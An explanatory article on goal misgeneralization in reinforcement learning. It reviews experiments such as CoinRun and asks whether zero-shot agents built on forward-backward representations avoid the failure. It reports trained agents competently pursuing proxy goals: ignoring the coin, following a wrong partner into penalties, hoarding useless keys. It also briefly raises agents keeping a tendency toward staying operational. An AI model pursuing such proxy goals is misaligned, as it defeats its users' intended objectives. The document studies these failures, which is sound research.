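# Does training an agent for every reward function prevent goal misgeneralization?

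## Goal misgeneralization and agents given their reward at test time

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. Most research on it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Designers usually choose a single reward before training begins. A zero-shot reinforcement learning agent instead trains without any task reward, and its user supplies one only when putting the agent to use, which researchers call test time. Since training never singles out a goal for such an agent, the question is whether it can still pursue the wrong one.

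### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

In the standard vocabulary, as in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The *agent*, the program that makes the decisions, observes the state and selects an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. The *reward function* assigns rewards to states and actions, and designers use it to express what counts as success.

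Learning adjusts the policy to collect more total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ<sup>*t*</sup> of its value, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that is a hundred steps away counts for about 3.7.

Agents often face conditions in use that differ from those in training. For example, a robot might learn to walk in a simulator and then walk on a real floor that is more slippery. Researchers call any such difference a *distribution shift*.

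### Competence in the service of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning with neural networks. An earlier version of the work, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), called it "objective robustness failure". By their definition, an agent trained on a reward *R* has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward after a distribution shift because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward *R′*. Such an *R′* is a *proxy goal*, which earned the same or nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but no longer does after the shift.

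Koch and colleagues use the word "appears" in that definition because they credit an agent with a goal whenever describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. They do not assume that the agent stores the goal anywhere or has desires. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) follow the same convention but extend the definition to any learning system, and add the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

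That condition separates goal misgeneralization from *capability failure*, in which an agent does nothing competent in a new situation, so observers can't infer a goal from its behaviour. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in the correct order. In training it often had a partner, a scripted bot that knew the order and went first. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they instead swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as skilfully as before and followed the partner from one penalty to the next, although it could observe the penalties. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, but this one ended with a large negative score, which is why researchers regard competent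 pursuit of a wrong goal as potentially worse than incompetence.

Koch and colleagues also formally tested the distinction on paths generated by fixed rules across a small grid. For each path, they computed whether the better explanation was an agent heading for some square or a device that merely reacts to the cell in front of it. Paths that led efficiently to the square where the goal used to be got a probability of 0.9999 for the "agent" explanation, the same as paths to the right square. Paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorized route got 0.0674. The method needs a prior probability for every candidate goal, and the computation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds, so larger experiments rely on observing the agent's behavior.

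A wrongly written reward is a separate problem. Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each piece of rubbish it picks up, and the robot learns to tip out the bin and start over. The robot scores very well, but the designer wrote the wrong reward. Koch and colleagues point out that an agent that has misgeneralized its goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues draw the contrast in terms of feedback. The robot's feedback was incorrect, while in goal misgeneralization the feedback was correct but fit more than one goal.

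### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward. Software generates the levels, so designers can train an agent on as many as they like.

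Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always in its usual place. They then deployed it on new levels where the coin was at a random but reachable position. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran into the coin on the way, and often it went past it to the far wall. Every reward in training had been correct, since the agent was rewarded only for touching the coin.

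A character that keeps running right will hit some coins by accident, so the raw success rate overstates how often the agent is pursuing the coin. Two replications addressed this problem. Shah and colleagues trained their own agent with a different learning algorithm and then made the coin invisible. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent earned nearly the same reward as with a visible coin, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by chance. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that only moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%. They attributed the 3.63-percentage-point gap to the trained agent's skill with monsters and lava, and they recorded the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their paper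 promotes a proprietary remedy, so they had some reason to show the standard agent at its worst, but the invisible-coin test came from another group and supports the same conclusion.

The published 2022 version of the original study also examines the two networks that the agent's learning algorithm trains together. The *actor* chooses the actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state. Koch and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from various stages of a level, some with the coin and some without. Its estimates rose steeply at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them, so the critic had learned to assign high value to the end wall. The experimenters then made the wall permeable. An actor with the same goal would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall,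 it went straight through and kept moving right. The actor and critic had learned different proxy goals, neither of them the coin, even though they were trained together on one correct reward.

### Why a correct reward can produce a wrong goal

On the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the end" required the same behaviour, so the reward did not favour either goal. Nothing in training determined which one the agent would follow when the two required different behaviour.

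*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy pursuing a proxy goal can pass training and still do badly in deployment if training levels rarely distinguish the proxy from the true goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best possible score on the true goal. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels are *C*-distinguishing while the rest are non-distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops within some tolerance ε of the optimum, so this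 policy counts as a success if α is no larger than ε. In deployment, where a larger fraction β of levels are *C*-distinguishing, such a policy can lose more than β times *C* on average.

Suppose training stops within 0.02 of the optimum and 1% of the levels have a moved coin. A policy that ignores coins loses at most 0.01, which is within that tolerance. In deployment, the same policy loses more than half of the achievable score if every level has a moved coin and ignoring it loses that much each time.

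The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. That depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Koch and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy more often if it is simpler than the true goal, easier to predict, or rewarded more frequently. In one of their maze experiments, they trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it always went for the star. The training reward had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from inductive bias, and it would be a mistake if the intended goal was to reach gems.

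Goal misgeneralization can also occur when the ambiguity is only partial. In another of their environments, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. Collecting keys had never earned reward in itself, but in training the number of keys had limited how many chests the agent could open.

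It is unclear how common goal misgeneralization is outside the laboratory. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were built to show the failure and so provide little evidence of how often it occurs, although they count the agent with the misleading partner as an example found "in the wild".

### Agents that receive their reward after training

All of these agents had one reward throughout training. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) defines a zero-shot agent, which trains without any reward. The agent first observes transitions in an environment, each recording a state, an action and the state that followed, and computes from them a compact summary of how the environment behaves. Somebody then specifies a reward function, and the agent must use the summary to return a good policy at once, by elementary computations and without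 further learning or planning. It is judged against an ordinary agent trained on the same records with the rewards for that task filled in. Ideally, the zero-shot agent comes close to the ordinary agent's score on any task.

The user can specify the reward as an explicit function, such as 1 at a chosen state and 0 everywhere else, or as a set of example states with their rewards, from which the agent has to infer the rewards of other states. The second way is more common. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes a dataset of state-reward pairs as the standard assumption of current methods.

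Touati and colleagues remark that one could in principle list all possible rewards up to some precision and learn the best policy for each beforehand, but this is impractical. Working methods have to exploit what different tasks have in common, since an agent that can get from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c* already knows a good deal about getting from *a* to *c*. The strongest method in Touati and colleagues' tests, the forward-backward representation, averaged 81% of the ordinary agent's score over 13 tasks with simulated walkers, runners and mazes. Zero-shot agents are now also called *behavioral foundation models*, and Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, point to promising results in controlling humanoid robots. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some methods said to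 train "without reward" use no reward signal, while others practise on arbitrary made-up rewards. Neither kind uses the user's eventual task in training.

An ordinary agent, by contrast, has its task built in, so the CoinRun agent has to train again for a new reward. A more flexible agent accepts a target state, such as a position to reach or an arrangement of objects to bring about. It can pursue many targets without retraining, but its designers have fixed the form of every task as "reach this state". Such an agent cannot take a reward that is graded at every step, such as one for running as fast as possible. A zero-shot agent is supposed to accept that kind of reward, as well as mixed instructions like "fetch this object while avoiding that area", an example from Touati and colleagues.

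The two lines of research also change different things at test time. In CoinRun the environment changed while the reward stayed the same, whereas the zero-shot setting gives the agent a new reward in the same environment. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), for example, includes a fixed environment in its definition of a behavioral foundation model. This contrast comes from comparing the definitions, not from a claim in either literature. Few papers connect the two subjects, so much of the evidence on whether zero-shot methods prevent goal misgeneralization comes from work with other aims.

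One view is that a zero-shot agent cannot learn the wrong goal in training, because training never fixes a goal and the agent pursues whatever reward its user supplies. Another view is that the error instead arises in the features the agent uses to describe states, the distribution of tasks it practises on, and the step that infers a reward from examples. On this second view, the agent would also keep tendencies that help with most rewards, such as staying operational.

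## How a zero-shot agent turns a reward into behaviour

The summary of the environment that a zero-shot agent learns in training is usually a *successor measure*, written *M*. *M* is the discounted time the agent will spend in each future state if it takes a particular action now and then follows a given policy. Peter Dayan defined it for finite environments in 1993 as the "successor representation", and Blier, Tallec and Ollivier extended it to continuous environments in 2021.

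### Future visits and the value of an action

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with three rooms. It picks one, enters it and stays there for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, its first step in the room counts as 1, the next as 0.9, the next as 0.81 and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The successor measure of entering the first room is therefore (10, 0, 0), meaning ten discounted steps in the first room and none in the other two. This count follows Touati and colleagues in starting with the state after the action, though some other papers also count the current state.

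Now let the rooms pay rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 per step. The *value* of an action, usually written *Q*, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking it. Entering the first room is worth 10 × 1 = 10, entering the second is worth nothing, and entering the third is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5. For any policy and any reward function *r*,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *M*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *r*(*s′*),

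where *s* is the current state, *a* is the action and the sum runs over all future states *s′*. The equation is exact, because it adds up the same rewards state by state instead of step by step.

The reward function appears only as the last factor. *M* depends on the environment and the policy but not on the task, so an agent can learn it from data without rewards. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* points out that the agent can then reuse *M* across tasks by changing only the reward. Once the agent has learned *M* for a policy, it can score that policy on a new task with one multiplication per state, without running the policy.

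However, finding the best policy is harder than scoring one. Every policy has its own *M*, and even an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has over a million policies that assign one action to each state. An agent that stored *M* for all of them would have to search through them whenever it received a reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reserves the strictest sense of "zero-shot" for methods whose test-time computation does not grow with the number of policies they encode. These methods avoid the search by labelling each policy with the reward for which it is best. The agent then converts any reward it receives into a label and follows the policy with that label.

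### Successor features

In a large environment, an agent cannot keep a separate entry for every future state. It can instead describe each state by a short list of numbers, its *features*, written φ(*s*). For a walking robot, these might be its forward speed and its energy use. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the agent only has to predict the discounted total of each feature. Researchers call these totals *successor features*. Suppose an action leads to a discounted total of 30 units of speed and 12 units of energy use. If the reward is twice the speed minus the energy use, the action's value is 2 × 30 − 12 = 48. If the user stops caring about energy, the value becomes 2 × 30 = 60, which the agent can calculate from the same predictions.

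In symbols, if *r*(*s*) = φ(*s*)·*w*, then *Q*(*s*, *a*) = ψ(*s*, *a*)·*w*, where *w* is the list of weights, ψ is the list of successor features, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Borsa and colleagues introduced *universal successor features*, where one network predicts ψ for a whole family of policies, each labelled with the weights for which it is best. At test time the agent fits *w* to the supplied reward and follows the policy labelled *w*. If the network's predictions are exact, this policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

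This method needs features that are either chosen by hand or learned through a separate objective. Touati and colleagues tested ten ways of producing them. Only one worked reliably across tasks and datasets, and it used features that tend to change little from one state to the next. It reached 74% of the ordinary agent's score and scored lower than the forward-backward representation, which needs no separate objective for its features.

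### The forward-backward representation

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning the features and the predictions together. Their *forward-backward (FB) representation* consists of two functions, *F* and *B*, each of which outputs a list of *d* numbers. Training adjusts them so that

*M*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*B*(*s′*) ρ(*s′*).

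The last factor, the state distribution ρ(*s′*), is the share of the training data in which the agent was at *s′*. Touati and Ollivier describe *F* as representing a state's future and *B* as representing the ways to reach a state. If the inner product of *F* and *B* is large, the agent will get to *s′* easily from *s*.

The remaining symbol, *z*, is the *task vector*, another list of *d* numbers. It is the label that selects a policy. The policy with label *z*, written π<sub>*z*</sub>, takes in each state the action *a* that maximizes

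*F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*z*.

When a reward *r* arrives, the agent computes its task vector as an average over the state distribution:

*z*<sub>*r*</sub> = average of *B*(*s*) *r*(*s*).

The formula for *z*<sub>*r*</sub> follows from the formula for *Q*. Replacing *M* with its factorization gives *Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*B*(*s′*) ρ(*s′*) *r*(*s′*). Since *F* does not depend on *s′*, it can move outside the sum. The remaining sum is *z*<sub>*r*</sub>, so the value of an action is *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*z*<sub>*r*</sub>. The function *B* therefore forms half of the agent's model of the environment and provides the features in which the agent records any reward it receives.

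We can work this out by hand for the three rooms. Let the state distribution ρ be uniform, with 1/3 for each room, and let *B* be *one-hot*, meaning it assigns each room a list with a single 1, namely (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, the average of *B* times the reward is *z* = (1/3, 0, 1/6). The successor measure of entering the first room is (10, 0, 0). The factorization requires *F*·*B* times 1/3 to equal this, so *F* for that action is (30, 0, 0). Its inner product with *z* is 30 × 1/3 = 10, the same value as before.

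| Room entered | *F* | Value when rewards are (1, 0, 0.5) and *z* is (1/3, 0, 1/6) | Value when rewards are (0, 1, 0.5) and *z* is (0, 1/3, 1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (30, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Second | (0, 30, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| Third | (0, 0, 30) | 5 | 5 |

If the user moves the reward of 1 from the first room to the second, *z* changes to (0, 1/3, 1/6) and the agent enters the second room instead, while *F* and *B* stay the same.

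If the user can name a target state, *z* = *B*(target) represents the task of reaching it, so no average is needed. To make an agent reach one position while avoiding others, Touati and Ollivier subtracted a multiple of *B* for each forbidden position from the target's vector. The agent succeeded in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the arcade game Ms. Pacman. When they added the vectors of two equally rewarding targets, the agent headed for the nearer one rather than a point between them, because *F* also takes *z* as an input and the combined vector therefore selects its own policy instead of blending two. They reported example paths for these combined tasks but no success rates, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it does.

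### The loop between the policy and *F*

In the example, *F* does not depend on *z* because the agent makes a single decision. If the agent can change rooms at every step, *F* does depend on *z*. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, an agent that enters the second room will leave it for the first one a step later. It spends one discounted step in the second room and nine in the first, so *F* for entering the second room is (27, 3, 0), and the value is 27 × 1/3 = 9. If the second room has the reward of 1 instead, the agent stays there, and *F* for the same action is (0, 30, 0). The task vector *z* is an input to *F*, where it determines how the agent will behave after its next action, and it is also used in the inner product with *F* to determine how much that future is worth.

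The definitions are therefore circular. *F* has to predict where the policy π<sub>*z*</sub> leads, but π<sub>*z*</sub> chooses its actions by consulting *F*. Touati and Ollivier's training procedure starts from random networks and improves both together. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw a recorded transition from the data, consisting of a state *s*, an action *a* and the next state *s*<sub>1</sub>. Independently draw another state *s′* and a random task vector *z*.
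2. Use the current *F* to find the action that π<sub>*z*</sub> would take in *s*<sub>1</sub>.
3. Move *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*B*(*s′*) towards γ times the same product computed from *s*<sub>1</sub> and that action. The time the agent will spend in *s′* should look the same from now as from one step later, apart from the discount.
4. Increase *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*B*(*s*<sub>1</sub>), since the agent did in fact arrive in *s*<sub>1</sub>.

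In the version of Touati and colleagues, training minimizes a loss that combines the last two steps:

average of [*F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*B*(*s′*) − γ *F̄*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>*z*</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>), *z*)·*B̄*(*s′*)]² − 2 × average of *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*B*(*s*<sub>1</sub>).

The bars mark copies of the networks that change slowly, which gives *F* and *B* a steadier target. Without the second term, the networks could reach a perfect score by outputting zero everywhere. Another term fixes the scale of *B*, since doubling *F* and halving *B* would leave their product unchanged. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* cites several methods that train on this kind of objective.

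If the actions are continuous, like the forces in a robot's joints, the agent cannot compare all of them to find the maximum. Touati and colleagues therefore train a separate policy network, which takes a state and a task vector and outputs an action that approximately maximizes *F*·*z*. The agent's behaviour then depends on how well this network approximates the maximum, as well as on *F*.

Training uses no reward from outside, but each task vector *z* represents a reward. Touati and colleagues add an auxiliary loss that explicitly trains *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*z* as the value of an action under a reward built from *B* and *z*. An FB agent thus practises maximizing many made-up rewards, and its features change as it does so. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* classifies the method as "pseudo reward-free". Training never commits an FB agent to a single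 goal, but the agent does pursue goals during training. Its designers choose the made-up rewards by choosing how to draw *z*, usually from a sphere of fixed radius, according to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### The optimality theorem and its conditions

Touati and Ollivier prove that this circular arrangement produces optimal behaviour if training is perfect. Suppose, for every task vector *z*, the policy π<sub>*z*</sub> maximizes *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*z* in every state, and the product of *F*, *B* and ρ exactly equals the successor measure of π<sub>*z*</sub>. Then for any bounded reward function *r* for which the average defining *z*<sub>*r*</sub> exists, the policy with label *z*<sub>*r*</sub> is optimal in that environment. The optimal value of action *a* in state *s* is *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*<sub>*r*</sub>)·*z*<sub>*r*</sub>.

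If the factorization is exact, then for every *z*, *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*z*<sub>*r*</sub> is the true value, under the reward *r*, of taking action *a* and then following π<sub>*z*</sub>. The policy labelled *z*<sub>*r*</sub> is defined to pick the action that maximizes *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*<sub>*r*</sub>)·*z*<sub>*r*</sub>, so in every state it takes the best action given how it will behave afterwards. Such a policy is optimal, by a standard result in reinforcement learning. In the version of the example where the agent can change rooms, the three values under the first reward are 10, 9 and 9.5, so the agent has no reason to leave the first room.

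The theorem's conditions are demanding. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact solution exists in a finite environment if *d* is at least the number of state-action pairs and every pair has some probability in the data. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that a smaller *d* cannot be exact. The three rooms need only three numbers because the reward depends only on the room, so *B* doesn't have to describe actions. In a continuous environment, no finite *d* is exact, so a practical agent can record only an approximation of most rewards.

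The data must also cover every state the agent can reach. If the data contain no visits to the third room, ρ is zero there, so no choice of *F* and *B* can make the product equal the time an agent would spend in that room.

Finally, the average that gives *z*<sub>*r*</sub> has to use the same state distribution as training. Suppose a user of the three-room agent labels ten examples, two from the first room with a reward of 1 and eight from the third with a reward of 0.5. Every label is correct, but the plain average over these examples is *z* = (0.2, 0, 0.4), which gives the rooms values of 6, 0 and 12. The agent therefore enters the third room, although the first has the higher reward, because more of the examples came from the third. Touati and Ollivier describe a correction that fits the reward to the features by linear regression.

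Neural networks never satisfy the conditions exactly, so Touati and Ollivier also prove a bound for approximate solutions. Let ε be the largest average error, over all starting states and actions, of *F*·*B* as an estimate of *M* divided by ρ, for the task vector in use. The resulting policy's total reward then falls short of the optimum by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. If γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, the highest possible total is 100, and an error of ε = 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 3. The successor measure also adds up to 100, so an error of one part in 10,000 in the predicted visits can reduce the total reward by up to 3% of the maximum. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the bound gives a strong guarantee only when the model is very accurate.

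### Whether training reaches the exact solution

The theorem assumes a perfect *F* and *B*, and it does not guarantee that training will find them. When an ordinary algorithm estimates the value of one fixed policy, each exact update multiplies the error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the correct value. Zheng and colleagues prove that the FB update lacks this property, because changing *F* also changes the policy whose future *F* is meant to predict. The usual proof of convergence therefore fails, and they describe whether training converges as an open question.

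They also tested it in an environment nearly as simple as the three rooms. From a starting state, the agent can stay where it is or move to one of two other states, which it then never leaves. The environment is so small that they could calculate the correct successor measures and optimal values directly. After 100,000 training steps, the error in the predicted successor measure had levelled off at about 0.04 instead of falling to zero, and the learned policies still differed slightly from the optimal ones. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes optimal values in a known way and leaves the best policy unchanged, but the learned values did not quite follow this rule. These errors are small, and an agent with them might still usually act well, but they show that FB training can miss the exact solution even in an environment with three states.

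Zheng and colleagues propose a variant, *one-step FB*, that removes the loop. It learns the successor measure of a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data, so its *F* no longer takes a task vector as input. In the same three-state environment, its errors fell to 10<sup>−7</sup> or less within 40,000 steps. But the agent picks the action that would be best if it returned to the data-collecting policy immediately afterwards. The optimality proof no longer applies, since it relies on the agent correctly predicting its own later choices.

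One-step FB nevertheless had a higher average score than FB in 8 of 10 groups of standard benchmark tasks, though many of the differences were within the variation between training runs. The largest gap was on a simulated four-legged robot, where one-step FB scored 645 and FB scored 246. On a two-legged walker, FB scored slightly higher, 400 to 379. Zheng and colleagues implemented both methods themselves and were promoting one of them, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Still, if a method without the optimality guarantee can match or beat one that has it in theory, the theorem is a poor guide to how well a trained FB agent will perform.

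### The reward that the agent actually optimizes

After computing the task vector, the agent no longer uses the user's reward. Touati and colleagues revealed each of their locomotion tasks through 10,000 states labelled with rewards, and the agent reduced them to a vector of 50 numbers. The features and the task vector together encode a *reconstructed reward*, which may differ from the one the user supplied. It equals

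*r̂*(*s*) = *B*(*s*)·*C*<sup>−1</sup>*z*,

where *C* is the average over the data of the matrix *B*(*s*)*B*(*s*)<sup>T</sup>, which records how the features vary together. In the three-room example, *C*<sup>−1</sup> simply multiplies by 3. The task vector (1/3, 0, 1/6) therefore gives back (1, 0, 0.5), exactly the reward that the user supplied. The mislabelled proportions in the earlier example, with *z* = (0.2, 0, 0.4), give (0.6, 0, 1.2), a reward that favours the third room.

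Touati and Ollivier prove that, for fixed features and a fully trained *F*, the agent's policy is optimal for the reconstructed reward, whether or not that reward matches the supplied one. If the agent computes the task vector over the training distribution, the reconstructed reward is the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the supplied reward on average over the data. Researchers can therefore use the reconstructed reward to identify what an FB agent is optimizing, instead of inferring it from behaviour as they had to with the CoinRun agent. This identification is precise only to the extent that *F* has learned what the proof assumes.

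*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* divides the errors of zero-shot methods into three sources: failing to extract the best policy from what the agent has learned, representing the reward imperfectly, and learning an imperfect model from limited data and computing power. In a grid world with 104 states, the methods it compared had similar total errors but from different sources. Its analysis takes the supplied reward as correct and the environment as unchanged. To follow a user's reward all the way to behaviour, one also has to consider the examples that express it and the environment in which the agent acts. There are then five links:

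1. The *labelled states* convey the task to the agent. Their rewards may be wrong, and even correct ones can mislead if the sample of states is unrepresentative.
2. The *task vector* compresses those labels into *d* numbers, by an average or another method of reward inference.
3. The *reconstructed reward* is what the task vector means in terms of the agent's features. It can leave out whatever the features do not describe.
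4. The *policy* turns the task vector into actions. It depends on the accuracy of *F* for that vector, and so on the task vectors with which the agent practised.
5. The *environment* determines where the actions lead. If somebody swaps the first two rooms after training, an agent with the right task vector and the right reconstructed reward will still walk into the room that pays nothing.

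## The case that a reward given at test time removes the problem

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization can occur only if the training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. A zero-shot agent can learn robust skills, but its training includes no intended goal, so it is hard to see what a proxy would correlate with.

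No published work appears to develop this observation into a full argument that zero-shot agents are immune. The parts of such an argument do exist, in papers on zero-shot reinforcement learning and in online discussions of AI safety. Put together in their strongest form, they run as follows:

1. An agent can misgeneralize its goal only if its training rewarded a fixed goal and a proxy earned nearly the same reward.
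2. A zero-shot agent trains without a fixed goal, so there is nothing for a proxy to imitate.
3. The agent's policy takes the goal as an input, the task vector, so the user sets the goal and doesn't have to hope that the agent learned it.
4. If training is perfect, the policy is optimal for whatever reward the user supplies.
5. Therefore no gap can open between the goal the agent learned in training and the goal it pursues in use.

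A zero-shot agent trained on CoinRun would practise running to the far wall, stopping on a ledge halfway, and going back to the start. Nothing in training would favour the wall over the other destinations. A user who rewarded touching the coin would be selecting one policy out of many. If the agent went to the wall anyway, the user could change the reward without retraining the agent.

The argument rests on two separate reasons. The first is that the cause of the failure is missing. This reason doesn't require perfect training, since an imperfect agent might act clumsily without having been pushed towards any particular wrong goal. The second is Touati and Ollivier's optimality theorem. A policy that is optimal for the supplied reward cannot sacrifice that reward to pursue something else. However, the theorem covers only a perfectly trained agent in the environment where it trained.

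The claim that the cause is missing also depends on how one defines the failure. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for an agent trained to maximize a reward *R*, so an agent trained without *R* falls outside the definition whatever it does. But its user still has a problem if it competently pursues the wrong thing. One could instead say that an agent with many tasks misgeneralizes if a request that led it to pursue one goal in training leads it to competently pursue a different goal in a new setting. A zero-shot agent could fail by that definition too.

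### Who holds which part

The case draws on claims about optimality and control from research on zero-shot reinforcement learning. Touati and colleagues want "controllable" agents that can follow arbitrary instructions in their environment. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* defines a behavioral foundation model as one that gives near-optimal policies for any reward function in a given system. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as optimizing policies for all possible tasks, but limits the guarantee of optimality to rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features. These claims concern how much of the supplied reward an agent collects, and it takes a further inference to conclude that the agent is therefore safe from goal misgeneralization.

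Touati and colleagues make the same qualification, but they also show that a few well-chosen features can be enough for an agent to act well. Suppose an agent moves left or right around a ring of 60 positions. It could use one feature per position, but two features, the sine and cosine of the position's angle, let it reach any position. If the user rewards a single position, the reconstructed reward is highest there and falls off gradually around the ring. The best policy is still to take the shorter way round, as it is under the user's original reward. An agent can therefore record a reward inexactly and still pursue the right goal.

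*Inner Alignment via Superpowers*, an AI safety proposal from a 2022 research programme, suggests addressing goal misgeneralization by occasionally giving an agent extra abilities in training, such as moving the coin, teleporting or walking through walls, and encouraging it to explore where it is unsure whether it will be rewarded. An agent that had only seen yellow coins might create a yellow line, get no reward for reaching it, then try a red coin and learn that coins earn reward. The agent would produce its own evidence for telling goals apart, so its designers wouldn't have to think of every proxy in advance.

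The proposal describes experiments but reports no results. One commenter noted that designers could get the same effect by applying the powers at random to the training environments. Another warned that good behaviour at low capability might not carry over to far higher capability. The proposal also keeps a fixed training reward, from which the agent still has to learn a single goal. It therefore supports practising on varied goals, but not the stronger claim that removing the training reward removes the problem.

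Another argument applies to systems that learn to predict which action people would judge best in hindsight, instead of learning to maximize a reward, but it does not transfer easily to FB agents. The argument is that mistakes in the training data should make such a system less accurate but should not give it a conflicting goal, because nothing in training pushes it towards any particular state of the world. FB agents train without the user's reward, but each of their policies learns to maximize a made-up one. If the user's request selects the wrong policy, the agent may competently pursue the wrong reward.

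One can also treat goal misgeneralization as a failure of task specification. A person expresses a task as a reward, a demonstration or a sentence, and usually leaves something out. If the expression fits several tasks, the agent may settle on the wrong one. On CoinRun's training levels, for example, the reward fit both reaching the coin and reaching the far wall, while a sentence could have named the coin. On this view, it helps if an agent takes its goal as an input, because the user can replace an ambiguous request with a more precise one. But a request at test time can be ambiguous too, so the same view also gives a reason to expect the problem to recur.

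### Evidence from varying the coin's position

If an agent learns a proxy goal because pursuing it always earns reward in training, then adding cases where it doesn't should weaken the proxy. Langosco and colleagues tested this by training CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of their levels. They counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin but still reached the end of the level, and separately how often it died or got stuck. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made agents pursue it far more reliably, even though running to the end still earned the full reward in the other 98%. More randomization helped further.

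A zero-shot agent's training could take this much further. Suppose its designers draw each task vector *z* uniformly from a sphere, and the made-up reward of a state is the sum of its features weighted by *z*. Since *z* and −*z* are equally likely, every state's reward averages to zero across tasks. Reaching the far wall would earn a reward under some task vectors and an equal penalty under others, so no destination could become a proxy merely because it was rewarded on average.

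But a little variety is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze game where it was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to that corner. The experimenters then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until it was quite large.

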